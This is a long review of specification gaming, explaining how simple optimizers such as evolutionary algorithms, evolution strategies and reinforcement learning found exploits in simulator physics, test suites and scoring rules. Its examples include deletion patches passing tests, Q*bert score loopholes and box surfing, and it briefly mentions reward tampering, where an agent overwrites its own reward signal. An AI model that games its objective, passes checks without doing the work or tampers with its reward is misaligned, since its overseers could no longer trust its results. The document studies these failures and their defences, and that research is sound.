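# Weak and Local Optimizers That Find Exploits in Simulators and Rule Systems

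## Local search, global search and what counts as an extreme exploit

In computing, optimization means searching for a candidate that scores high on some number, called the objective. The candidate may be a robot's body, a strategy for a video game or a patch for a faulty program. Researchers who work with artificial evolution call the objective fitness, and those in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, call it reward. Designers choose an objective as a proxy for something they want, but a candidate can score high on the proxy without providing what they want. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have watched very simple search procedures find such candidates.

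Weimer reported in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) that GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty software, "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which is always in order. GenProg has no concept of sorting and doesn't plan; it alters code at random and counts the tests that the altered code passes. Its result raises the question of whether finding an extreme exploit requires a strong search of the whole space of candidates, or whether a procedure like this one is enough. Some writers on AI safety attribute the danger to strong search. In a comment on the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, for example, a reader argues that generating all plans and picking the argmax, the option with the highest score, would return a plan that fools the grader. Whether methods like GenProg count against that view depends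 on how each method uses its trials and on what "extreme" means.

### How the methods search

The textbook *Essentials of Metaheuristics* describes metaheuristics as a last resort before random or brute-force search, for problems where people can grade a solution but don't know how to find a good one. People often picture the candidate solutions as a landscape, where each candidate is a point on the ground and its score is the height there.

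Brownlee's *Clever Algorithms* describes random sampling as drawing candidates uniformly from the entire space, each independently of the ones before. The procedure scores every candidate and keeps the best, but it doesn't use the scores to choose later candidates, so the thousandth draw has the same chance of success as the first.

Hill climbing is the simplest local search. It makes a slightly changed copy of a candidate, replaces the original if the copy scores higher, and repeats. This works where similar candidates tend to have similar scores. It gets stuck on any peak where every small change lowers the score, even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere. All the starting points that lead to the same peak form its basin. Step size matters because tiny steps cannot cross a valley, large steps keep overshooting the top, and very large steps turn hill climbing into random sampling.

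An evolutionary algorithm does something similar with many candidates at once. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, reduce it to copying, variation and selection, all of which a computer can carry out on any data structure. A deliberately bare version comes from Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*. Their candidates were neural networks that play Atari video games. Each network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what appears on the screen, and each consists of more than four million numbers, written together as θ. The algorithm runs like this:

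1. Create 1,000 random networks, let each play one episode of the game and record its score.
2. Keep the top scorers as parents.
3. Make each child by picking a parent at random and adding a little random noise to all its numbers: θ′ = θ + σε, where ε is the noise and σ sets its size.
4. Carry the best network over unchanged, and repeat.

Many evolutionary algorithms also recombine two parents into one child. This one did not.

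Evolution strategies, despite the name, keep only one current candidate. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used, the program makes n noisy copies of θ, measures the score Fᵢ of each, and then shifts θ towards the noise that went with high scores:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here α sets the length of the step. The program discards the noisy copies after each step and keeps only the updated centre. Salimans and colleagues point out that this method climbs a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the landscape, in which the height at a point is the average score of its neighbourhood. A single high-scoring candidate on a very narrow peak therefore moves the centre only a little, and the program reduces its effect further by replacing scores with ranks. As σ shrinks, the method becomes more like the standard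 way of estimating a slope, which is to change the input slightly and measure how much the output changes.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning also takes small steps up an estimated slope, but it puts the randomness in the actions instead of the parameters. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples from those probabilities. The algorithm then makes the actions from well-rewarded episodes more probable. The slope is the average of R(a)∇log p(a; θ), where R(a) is the total reward of a sequence of actions and ∇log p(a; θ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sequence more likely. The statistical noise in this estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, whereas the noise in the evolution strategies estimate hardly depends on the length of the episode. The two methods can also find different odd solutions. When Salimans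 and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, evolution strategies produced sideways and backwards gaits that they never observed with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. Such and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a mutated network behaves consistently for a whole episode, so each mutation tests an entire way of behaving, while action noise tests many separate deviations.

Exhaustive search scores every candidate and returns the one with the highest score, the argmax. It is the only method here that always does so, and it finds an isolated spike in the score as reliably as a broad hill. But it is infeasible for most spaces of interest. Even if each parameter of a four-million-parameter network could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of four million networks to score. The argmax searcher is therefore an idealization, useful for stating arguments.

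The budgets in the table come from Such and colleagues, who compared several methods on thirteen Atari games and measured the budgets in frames, the individual images a game displays. Their policy-gradient example is A3C.

| Method | Step size | Memory | Lookahead | Typical number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None; every draw is fresh | Best candidate so far | None | About 1 billion frames |
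| Hill climbing | Small | Current candidate | None | One per step, until time runs out |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Small, occasionally large | A population, here 1,000 | None | 1,000 per generation for 348 to 1,834 generations (1 billion frames) |
| Evolution strategies | Small, along an averaged slope | One set of parameters | None | 1 billion frames |
| Policy gradient | Small, along an estimated slope | One set of parameters, often with a learned estimate of future reward | No planning | 1 billion frames |
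| Exhaustive search | None | Best candidate so far | Unnecessary | Every candidate |

Some of these methods are partly local and partly global. A global search compares candidates across the whole space. A population of random starting points does a little of that, and so does a hill climber that restarts from a new random point whenever it stops improving. In the Atari experiments, the evolutionary algorithm beat the final score of DQN, a reinforcement learning method, within a single generation on the games Skiing and Venture. No selection had happened by then, so those scores came from random sampling alone.

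A population can still get stuck, because after some generations its members descend from a few successful parents and sit close together. Such and colleagues also built a maze in which a simulated robot earned more reward the nearer it came to the goal in a straight line, and they placed dead ends where following that reward would lead it. The evolutionary algorithm ended up in a dead end despite its large population, and evolution strategies, DQN and a policy-gradient method also failed. The same evolutionary algorithm reached the goal when it ignored the reward and selected robots that ended up somewhere new.

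### Weak and local are different properties

"Local" describes where an optimizer looks, while "weak" describes its resources. A weak optimizer has a small budget of trials, no model of the system it searches and no planning. A search that makes a hundred random draws from the whole space is global and very weak. A program that builds an accurate model of a machine and then spends a year of computing on small refinements to one design is local but not weak. People tend to confuse the two terms because hill climbing with a modest budget is both local and weak.

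Budget is the hardest of the three ingredients to judge, because it comes in degrees and means little except in relation to the size of the search space. A billion frames is a lot of Atari play but very little for searching a space with four million dimensions.

More complex search methods do not reliably score higher either. In the Atari game Frostbite, a player must jump along moving rows of ice to build an igloo and then enter it. Less than an hour of random sampling found a network that did this and scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. The network's median score over 200 new starts was 3,170, so its success did not depend on one starting position. It was a standout example, though, as random sampling's overall score on the game was 1,164. DQN had also trained on only a fifth as many frames. Across the thirteen games, DQN outscored random sampling on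 ten and the evolutionary algorithm outscored random sampling on all of them. Using feedback to guide the search therefore usually helps, but a high score alone is poor evidence that a powerful search produced it.

### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a way of scoring high that the designer did not intend and would reject on seeing it. The definition includes rejection because search also finds surprising solutions that people welcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. The paper places it on the same spectrum as the solution found by a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a block's underside and flipped the block over. It concedes that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.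 The distinction therefore depends on whether the designer accepts the solution.

The title phrase "specification gaming" has become the general name for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers several quite different faults.

A simulator bug is a place where the simulated physics differs from the physics its designers wanted to reproduce. When the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures, some exploited the simulator's crude method of calculating motion in separate time steps. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but when a creature twitched small body parts very quickly, the method's errors accumulated and pushed the creature through the water at impossible speeds.

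A scoring loophole can exist even when the physics is flawless, because the rule works as written but rewards something its author did not want. Sims scored land creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for legs or snakelike movement, but got tall, rigid bodies that briefly moved fast by falling over, without breaking the simulated physics.

A measurement error is a fault in observing or checking the result that makes the recorded score differ from the true one. The sorting program is an example if the true score is whether it sorts. The line between measurement errors and scoring loopholes is not sharp, and Lehman and colleagues classify the case under misspecified fitness functions, which is reasonable if the objective was only to pass those tests. Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the stored objective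 itself, for instance by overwriting its reward signal on the computer where it runs.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that even simulator bugs matter outside simulators, because the agent exploits a false assumption made by the designer. For example, someone who automates traffic routing may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. This argument seems right, and it is a reason to study all these faults together, although they need different repairs. The swimmers need better physics, the falling towers need a different rule, and the sorting program needs more thorough tests.

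### Three meanings of "extreme"

People call an exploit extreme for reasons that have little to do with one another.

One reason is the size of the score. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and measured how far the block that started out lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures improved on earlier jumps nearly tenfold. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and instead of jumping they kicked the foot of the pole upwards and fell head first. The empty list, by contrast, earned an unremarkable score, the same one a genuine repair would have earned by passing the tests.

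Behaviour can also be extreme in the sense of being far from what the designers expected. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it depends on the experimenter. Surprise also fades, because a trick looks obvious in hindsight once someone has explained it. One evolved lens system in their collection contained a lens more than twenty metres thick, though it met every formal requirement. It outperformed two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, a respectable margin but far less than tenfold.

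An exploit can also count as extreme because it is rare, meaning that random sampling would almost never find it. If a single draw finds the exploit with probability p, then n independent draws find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, a thousand draws succeed about one time in a thousand, and three million draws succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The value of p depends on where the draws come from. The random Atari networks all came from a region near the origin of the parameter space, and Such and colleagues suspect that good policies are unusually common there.

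Of the three meanings, rarity bears most directly on how strong a search has to be, but an exploit that is extreme in the other two senses can easily seem rarer than it is. The best evidence comes from GenProg. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, and found that 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deletes functionality. Some of these deletions opened security holes, yet they were easy to find. For most of the faults, the broken program already passed every test but one, so a successful patch scored exactly one point more, with no partial credit on the way. Qi and colleagues observe that evolutionary search easily turns into random search under these conditions, and a rival tool that used random search from the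 start reportedly needed fewer trials. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a program that could do little except delete code. It found test-passing patches for 27 faults, compared with 18 for GenProg.

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, by GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), gives part of the explanation. It notes that GenProg's patches are usually edits of one or two lines, and that around 30 per cent of random changes to source code do not harm a program's observed behaviour. It adds that tests are always partial, so some program will always pass them without doing the whole job. Random editing can therefore make many changes without breaking what the tests check, and in almost any program a small edit can remove a lightly tested feature. The empty list is the same kind of exploit. It looks outrageous, but its score is ordinary and it was probably not rare.

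Lehman and colleagues report that evolution found the falling towers and the twitching swimmers, but they don't estimate how often random bodies would have done the same, so it is unknown how rare these exploits are under random sampling. Chance would probably produce a tall body that topples over fairly often. A creature that twitches at just the right rate seems less likely, but that is a guess. Krakovna and colleagues write that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. If "intricate" means rare under random sampling, this is certainly true when the poorer algorithm is random sampling. Whether a hill climber would miss the exploit depends on whether a half-finished version already scores better than none.

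## Bugs in simulated physics

One common kind of error in simulated physics rewards even a half-finished exploit, and a little algebra shows why. Simple searches have also found errors that give no such gradual reward, in one case almost at once.

### Where the errors enter

A simulator calculates motion in short time steps of length h rather than continuously. It stores each body's position and velocity, calculates the forces acting at that instant, and uses them to update the position and velocity for the next step. Each update is an approximation because the real forces would change during the step.

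The simplest way to make the jump is the explicit Euler method. It moves the body at its old velocity for the whole step and changes the velocity according to the old force. For a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and a number ω that measures how fast the spring oscillates, the rules are:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h·vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h·ω²·xₙ

A real spring of this kind would keep its energy, E = ½(v² + ω²x²) per unit of mass, constant for ever. Substituting the two rules into that formula gives a different result:

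Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + h²ω²)·Eₙ

The simulated spring gains energy at every step. With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, a weight released from rest at x = 1 starts with an energy of 0.5. After one step its velocity is −0.1, but it is still at x = 1 because its old velocity was zero. It has gained kinetic energy without losing any potential energy, so its total energy has risen to 0.505. Each step multiplies the energy by the same factor, which depends only on the product hω.

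| hω | Energy gain per step | Energy after 100 steps, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.15 | 2.25% | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 50 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 5,500 |

Faster oscillation and longer time steps both create more energy, and there is no threshold. If a creature twitches ten per cent faster, so that hω is 0.11 instead of 0.10, it ends with 3.3 times its starting energy instead of 2.7. Where the score rises with speed, a search that tries small changes will keep the faster twitch and then try an even faster one. Drag and friction remove energy, so a simulated creature in water gains less than this bare spring does.

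Halving the time step cuts the 2.7-fold growth to about 1.65-fold over the same simulated period, but doubles the computing. Updating the velocity first, and then moving the body at the new velocity, stops the upward drift for any hω below 2 without extra computing.

Collisions cause a separate error because many simulators check for contact only at the end of a time step. With a step of 0.05 seconds, a foot moving down at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between checks, so it can be deep inside the floor before the program detects contact. Simulators commonly then push the foot out with a force that grows with its depth, as a compressed spring would. Real springy ground would have slowed the foot on the way in, absorbing as much energy as it later returned. The simulated floor doesn't slow the foot on the way in but still pushes it out at full strength, so the foot leaves faster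 than it arrived.

Simulated physics can also fail through numerical overflow. If a simulator stores a force as an unsigned 16-bit integer, the largest value it can hold is 65,535, and adding one gives zero. A programmer may also leave out a law of nature because no sensible design would break it.

### Creatures that drew energy from the time step

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's twitching swimmers exploited a crude method, Euler's. The spring is only a simplified model of their trick, because it oscillates in place while the swimmers turned the surplus energy into forward motion. The anecdote does not explain how they did this. Sims's published 1994 system used a more accurate method, which samples the forces several times within each step and shortens the step when the estimated error grows. Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak,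 even one caused by rounding.

The jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. A collision either triggers the error or doesn't, so there is no obvious way for selection to approach it gradually. Chance may have produced the first such jump, since creatures with randomly assembled bodies and flailing parts probably hit themselves often, and selection could then have built on it. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still shows outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

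Commercial physics engines had this problem too. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial engine. Some creatures evolved movements whose forces were too great for the engine to resolve in steps of 0.05 seconds. Numerical errors built up until the creature exploded and its body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey made their program count the engine's warnings, abandon any creature that caused too many, and watch for excessive speeds. They don't say whether exploding creatures scored well, though a fitness based on distance travelled could easily have favoured them. After trying other engines, they concluded that all had some weakness of this sort and that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into it.

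A less direct exploit appeared in soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) built simulated robots from up to 1,000 small cubic cells, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass had moved after ten of these cycles. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot. It rated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps than robots with few cells.

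Lehman and colleagues report that the search reduced the robots to a few cells, which led to long time steps. The bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force then pushed them out. Repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. These robots exploited the simulator by raising the time step h, rather than ω as Sims's swimmers had. The team responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, setting a larger minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

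It is unclear whether a robot scored slightly higher with each cell it lost, because losing cells also meant losing muscle. But the search may not have depended on such gradual gains. In the encoding that Cheney and colleagues favoured, a small evolving network determines whether each point in space contains a cube and what the cube is made of, so one mutation can remove a large part of the body at once.

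### Overflow, missing laws and walls that failed to stop anyone

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the equipment that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to slow the plane. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect controllers, which seemed to brake even heavy bombers efficiently. They did this by creating a force so large that its value overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the controllers earned a perfect score.

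More force means more stress and a worse score until the number overflows, so a hill climber that started from moderate braking would presumably back away from higher force before reaching the exploit. The speed of the discovery suggests that some of the earliest candidates may have overflowed the calculation before selection had much effect, since randomly assembled programs can easily produce huge numbers. If so, the exploit was outrageous but common, like the deletions that Qi and colleagues found among GenProg's patches.

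In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, Feldt (1998) used the brake as a test bed, developing 435 versions of the controller with genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) to study how their failures differed. Lehman and colleagues add that the overflow led Feldt to theories about deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

Game developers have used reinforcement learning agents to find bugs. In a test level described in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one wall lacked its collision mesh, the invisible surface that makes an object solid. A reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to walk through the wall to reach more reward, while a scripted agent did not exploit the gap. The learning agent was useful for finding such faults because it was trained without assumptions about how people were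 supposed to play the game.

In the 2005 video game *NERO*, robots evolve during play. Players put walls around their robots to train them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

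William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cage called a buckyball. They scored each arrangement with a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The model did not forbid atoms from occupying the same point in space, so the algorithm put them all at one point, which gave a very low energy but is physically impossible. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the algorithm then got another excellent score by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

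People had checked the energy model carefully, but presumably on arrangements like those that occur in nature or that a physicist would propose. The search was not limited to such arrangements, and its best-scoring results were ones on which the model had not been validated.

### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning has produced a similar list of exploits, using far more computation. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The reward included no term for using the objects. The agents were trained with PPO, a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any single update.

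The first version of the playground had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning, reports that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to keep a ramp from the seekers by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which made it slip through the boundary wall.

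The exploit that took longest to appear was box surfing. By then the hiders had learned to build shelters, the seekers to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the area. The researchers thought the contest would end there. Instead, seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box across the floor to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it moved the box too.

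Box surfing needs a long series of actions that brings a seeker no reward until it sees a hider. A lone agent moving at random would have little chance of completing it. But the seekers had already learned to climb ramps, because doing so had once brought reward directly, so they only had to discover the part that involved the box. In effect, the hiders had created intermediate rewards. Baker and colleagues did not fix the flaw during this experiment, but the hiders countered it by locking every box before they built a shelter.

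### A simulator learned from data

In all these cases, people had written the faulty physics. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained a neural network to imitate a game and then evolved a player inside the imitation. The game was a *Doom* scenario in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

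The procedure went as follows:

1. A program played 10,000 games with random moves and recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next set of numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current state and the player's move. This network served as the simulator.
4. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which adjusts the spread and direction of its random changes as it goes, evolved a controller with just 1,088 parameters inside that simulator.
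5. The finished controller played the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in *Doom* itself. The simulator was trained only on random play, and it was inaccurate in situations that random play had rarely produced. The controller also received the simulator's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), suggests that this weakness may be why many earlier researchers who trained such models did not fully replace the real environment with them.

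Ha and Schmidhuber used randomness to counter the exploits. Their simulator predicts a range of possible futures, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the program samples from that range. They evolved controllers at several temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. Random play survives 210 steps on average.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
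|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At low temperatures, the controllers played almost perfectly in the simulator but did no better than random play in the actual game. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller solved the game. Higher temperatures added more randomness and made learning worse.

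The table is good evidence that added randomness helped, but weaker evidence about exploits. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator was almost deterministic and could not switch into the state where fireballs appear, so the simulated monsters never fired. Any controller would have scored well there, so the 2,086 does not reflect a clever search. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, which made the simulator more faithful, but it also made the tricks for extinguishing them less dependable, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. The simulated score was highest at 0.10, and only testing in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best setting.

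### How much search the exploits took

Most of the evolutionary cases come from researchers' recollections, which describe the exploit in detail but omit when it appeared.

| Case | Search method | Number of trials | When the exploit appeared | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Evolutionary algorithm, 300 creatures per generation | About 12,000 to 24,000 creatures in a typical published run | Not recorded | Better integration; corrected collision code |
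| Cheney's soft robots | Evolutionary algorithm, 30 robots per generation | About 30,000 per published run | Not recorded | More damping, larger bodies, new time-step rule |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Genetic programming | Not recorded | Almost immediately | Not recorded |
| *NERO* | Evolutionary algorithm running during play | Not recorded | During development, consistently | Bug closed off |
| Carbon atoms | Evolutionary algorithm | Not recorded | Not recorded; another followed the first patch | Superposition forbidden, then project dropped |
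| Box surfing | PPO with two competing teams | Hundreds of millions of games | After 380 million games | None; hiders learned to lock the boxes |
| *World Models* | CMA-ES, 64 controllers per generation, 16 games each | 1,024 simulated games per generation | In the initial experiments | More randomness |

The figures for Sims and Cheney describe the published experiments, but the exploits appeared while the researchers were still getting their systems to work. The figures therefore indicate the scale of the search, not how many trials it took to find a given exploit. That scale was small even by the standards of the day. Taylor and Massey used almost the same settings as Sims, and a typical run took four to eight hours on a single PC. None of these evolutionary searches planned ahead or built a model of the physics, so they fit the description of a weak optimizer well. The *Doom* controller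 fits slightly less well because it received a trained network's predictions, although CMA-ES itself used only the scores.

Box surfing does not fit the pattern of weak optimizers finding exploits. PPO is a local method, and the agents had no model of the simulator and did no planning, but their 380 million games of 240 steps add up to about 91 billion steps, some ninety times the billion frames that Such and colleagues allowed for an Atari game. The outcome also depended on scale. The standard set-up took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage at which hiders locked away the ramps, and when Baker and colleagues cut the data used for each update to a quarter or an eighth, training never converged. Training also used a second network to estimate future rewards, which received information about the whole playground, including what was hidden from the agents. Without that information,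 the teams never got past using ramps on the same computing budget.

Hide-and-seek is therefore evidence that a local search can find an intricate exploit, but not that a weak search can. The early habit of running away behind a wall was much simpler and may have needed far less training, though Dharna and colleagues give no figure for it.

### Noise as a defence

Evolutionary roboticists were using randomness against simulator bugs two decades before *World Models*. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, evolved controllers in deliberately simple simulators and then ran them on real robots. Jakobi identified which features of a simulator matched reality well enough to rely on, and varied the rest at random from trial to trial. A controller that depended on one of the varied features would do well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favoured controllers that ignored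 them. Roboticists now use the same idea, called domain randomization. They randomize quantities such as friction, mass and motor strength for each training episode, so that a policy cannot rely on any single value.

A trick that succeeds only at one exact friction or timing gets a low average score over many randomly varied trials. Salimans and colleagues describe a similar blurring in evolution strategies, but there the variation is in the candidate rather than the simulated world.

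Noise therefore protects against narrow exploits but does little about broad ones. Under the Euler method, the spring gains energy at every position and velocity. If the spring were jolted or its mass changed from trial to trial, a faster twitch would still have the advantage. Randomizing the time step would change only the size of the gain, so Sims needed a better integration method.

Randomization can even help agents find an exploit, as it did in hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues varied the number of players and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the layout of the walls, and all six stages of play appeared, including box surfing. When they removed the walls and put one player on each team, only two stages appeared, and no agent learned to surf. The flaw, which let agents push without touching the ground, was the same in every layout. The variation gave the agents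 a richer set of situations in which to learn the skills that led to it.

Jakobi's method also requires a designer to suspect that a feature is unreliable before randomizing it, so the *NERO* team could hardly have randomized a bug it had never noticed.

A cruder protection is to keep the search away from strange states altogether. Simulations of walking robots commonly end a trial as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing and makes learning steadier. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this rule and searched for as many different gaits as possible, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The team had assumed that no humanoid could travel with its feet off the ground all the time. The simulated robot fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor. Since the team wanted variety,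 this was a welcome surprise and not an exploit, but the usual rule would have hidden it, because a limit that blocks unexamined behaviour blocks good solutions as well as bad ones.

Learned simulators make the designer's task even harder, and Dharna and colleagues report in 2026 that researchers increasingly train agents inside them. In the *Doom* experiment, the simulator was a network with about 1.7 million parameters, none of them written by a person, so no one could mark its unreliable parts as Jakobi did. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a repeating cycle in which the controller plays in the real environment, the simulator learns from the new recordings, and the controller then trains in the improved simulator. This supplies data from the places the controller visits, including those it reaches by trying an exploit. They needed only one pass for *Doom* and did not test whether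 repeated passes would remove exploits faster than the controller could find new ones.

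## Loopholes in scoring and in written rules

Sims's land creatures scored well by falling over, since the rule as he wrote it rewarded average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. They obeyed the simulated gravity and friction, so better physics would not have stopped them. The only way to close such a loophole is to change the rule, and the new rule may also have a loophole.

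### Falling towers and a jumping score

Selection favoured height because taller creatures travelled further when they fell. When a rigid column of height H topples, its centre lands about H/2 to one side. Averaged over the ten simulated seconds of a creature's life, that is a speed of H/20, so a one-metre column scores 0.05 metres per second and a two-metre column scores 0.1. Any extra height therefore raises the score, and falling requires no coordination. Legs could carry a creature much further, but only if they pushed at the right moments. Some of the towers also turned somersaults, which kept them moving forward for longer.

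The exploit was therefore easy for the search to find. Any random body that stood tall and unsteady would have scored above zero in the first generation, and each increase in height would have raised its score. Sims closed the loophole by making every creature collapse before scoring began. The program first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking.

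Krcah's jumping contest needed more than one repair. The first rule scored a creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. According to Lehman and colleagues, this produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that did jump, rising about 7 centimetres off the ground. If their centre of gravity lay halfway up the body, it peaked at roughly 14.5 centimetres. A motionless tower 29 centimetres tall, with its centre of gravity also halfway up, gets the same score, and each further centimetre of height adds half a centimetre to the score. Towers evolved only occasionally, so jumping and standing tall seem to have been separate local optima, with most runs ending at jumping.

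Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored zero, since its lowest block never left the ground. But the new rule only required that one block to rise, and the pole creatures raised it by toppling. A longer pole swings its foot higher, and even a clumsy topple lifts the foot a little, so each step towards this exploit probably raised the score too. Krcah first noticed the implausibly good scores and understood them only after watching the creatures move.

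Sims had measured jumping slightly differently, by the height of whichever part was lowest at that moment. The pole creatures would have scored very little under that rule, because their heads were near the ground while their feet were in the air. But the stricter rule did not protect against faulty physics, and Sims's jumpers got into the air through the error in the collision code.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

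The best-documented case comes from *Q\*bert*, an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks with about 1.7 million parameters to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy from the 1970s that is even plainer than the one Salimans and colleagues had used:

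1. Make 798 copies of the current network, add random noise to each, and let each copy play one game.
2. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise from the best 50.
3. Move the current network by a weighted average of that noise, then repeat.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + σ · Σ wᵢεᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i)

where i is the copy's rank and the weights add up to one. The top copy gets a weight of about 8 per cent and the fiftieth gets about 0.02 per cent. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that stumbles on a million points moves the network no further than a copy that wins its generation by ten points. A freak result cannot take over the search in one step. It has to recur, or neighbouring networks have to share some of its advantage.

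Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. A thousand updates take about 800,000 games, and the runs completed at most a few thousand updates. The method had no model of the game and did no planning, but it used a lot of computation.

It found two exploits. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the edge of the pyramid, and the enemy follows it and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the jump loses a life but the points for the kill earn a new one, so the agent can repeat the trick indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a known bug, in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, this is a pure scoring loophole, because the reward for killing the enemy outweighs the loss of the life.

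In the other exploit, the agent completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the game ends at the time limit of 100,000 frames. The score display only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over repeatedly. The team could not explain why the game did this, and the game's developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug either.

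The average scores below come from 30 test games for each trained network. The comparison method is the team's own version of the strategy Salimans and colleagues used, which resembles policy-gradient learning because it follows an estimated gradient. The training times assume 800 processors working at once.

| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evolution strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
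| Plain evolution strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| Slope-following strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| Slope-following strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

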